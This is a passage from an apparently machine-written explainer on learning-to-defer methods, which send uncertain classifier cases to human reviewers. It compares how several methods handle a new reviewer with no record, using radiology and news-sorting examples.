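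Deferring the same images as the baseline but using the learned choice of reviewer might work better than either design. The baseline's classifier was right on about 88% of the images it kept. If the images it deferred had gone to reviewers who were right 68% of the time, its overall accuracy would have been about 77%. This assumes the learned choice of reviewer would work as well on those images, which the experiment didn't test.

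In a separate test, three simulated reviewers sorted 100,000 news stories into four categories. Each started with perfect accuracy on two categories and guessed on the other two. Their strengths gradually shifted to other categories, and they were not always available. The system's accuracy rose during the test, and it kept picking reviewers who were good at the stories it sent them. However, gradual change is easier to adapt to than a sudden replacement with different strengths.

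### What each method needs to know

The methods differ most on a new reviewer's first day, before she has any record:

| Method | What it needs to know about her | What it does without a record |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, fixed deferral rate | Nothing | Sends her the same cases as her predecessor |
| Confidence, tuned threshold | About 100 labelled answers near the threshold | Uses the old threshold |
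| Bary and colleagues | 140 to 800 labelled answers, plus more to retune the deferral rate | Gives her a score of zero and picks someone else |
| Tailor and colleagues | 50 to 140 labelled answers | Keeps nearly 99% of cases |
| Strong and colleagues | A few labelled answers per class | Relies on the starting estimate |
| *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* | Whether she was right on each case it sends her | Learns about her partly by random assignment |
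| Learned rule for one named reviewer | Often thousands of labelled answers | Treats her as her predecessor |

The conformal rule gives a new reviewer a score of zero, so she receives no cases as long as colleagues with records are available. She therefore can't build a record unless the hospital gives her a set of old films to read. The system of Tailor and colleagues keeps nearly all cases for the model, which is cautious only if the model is good enough to work alone. A hospital would do better to send the films on which the model is right 55% of the time to almost any qualified radiologist.
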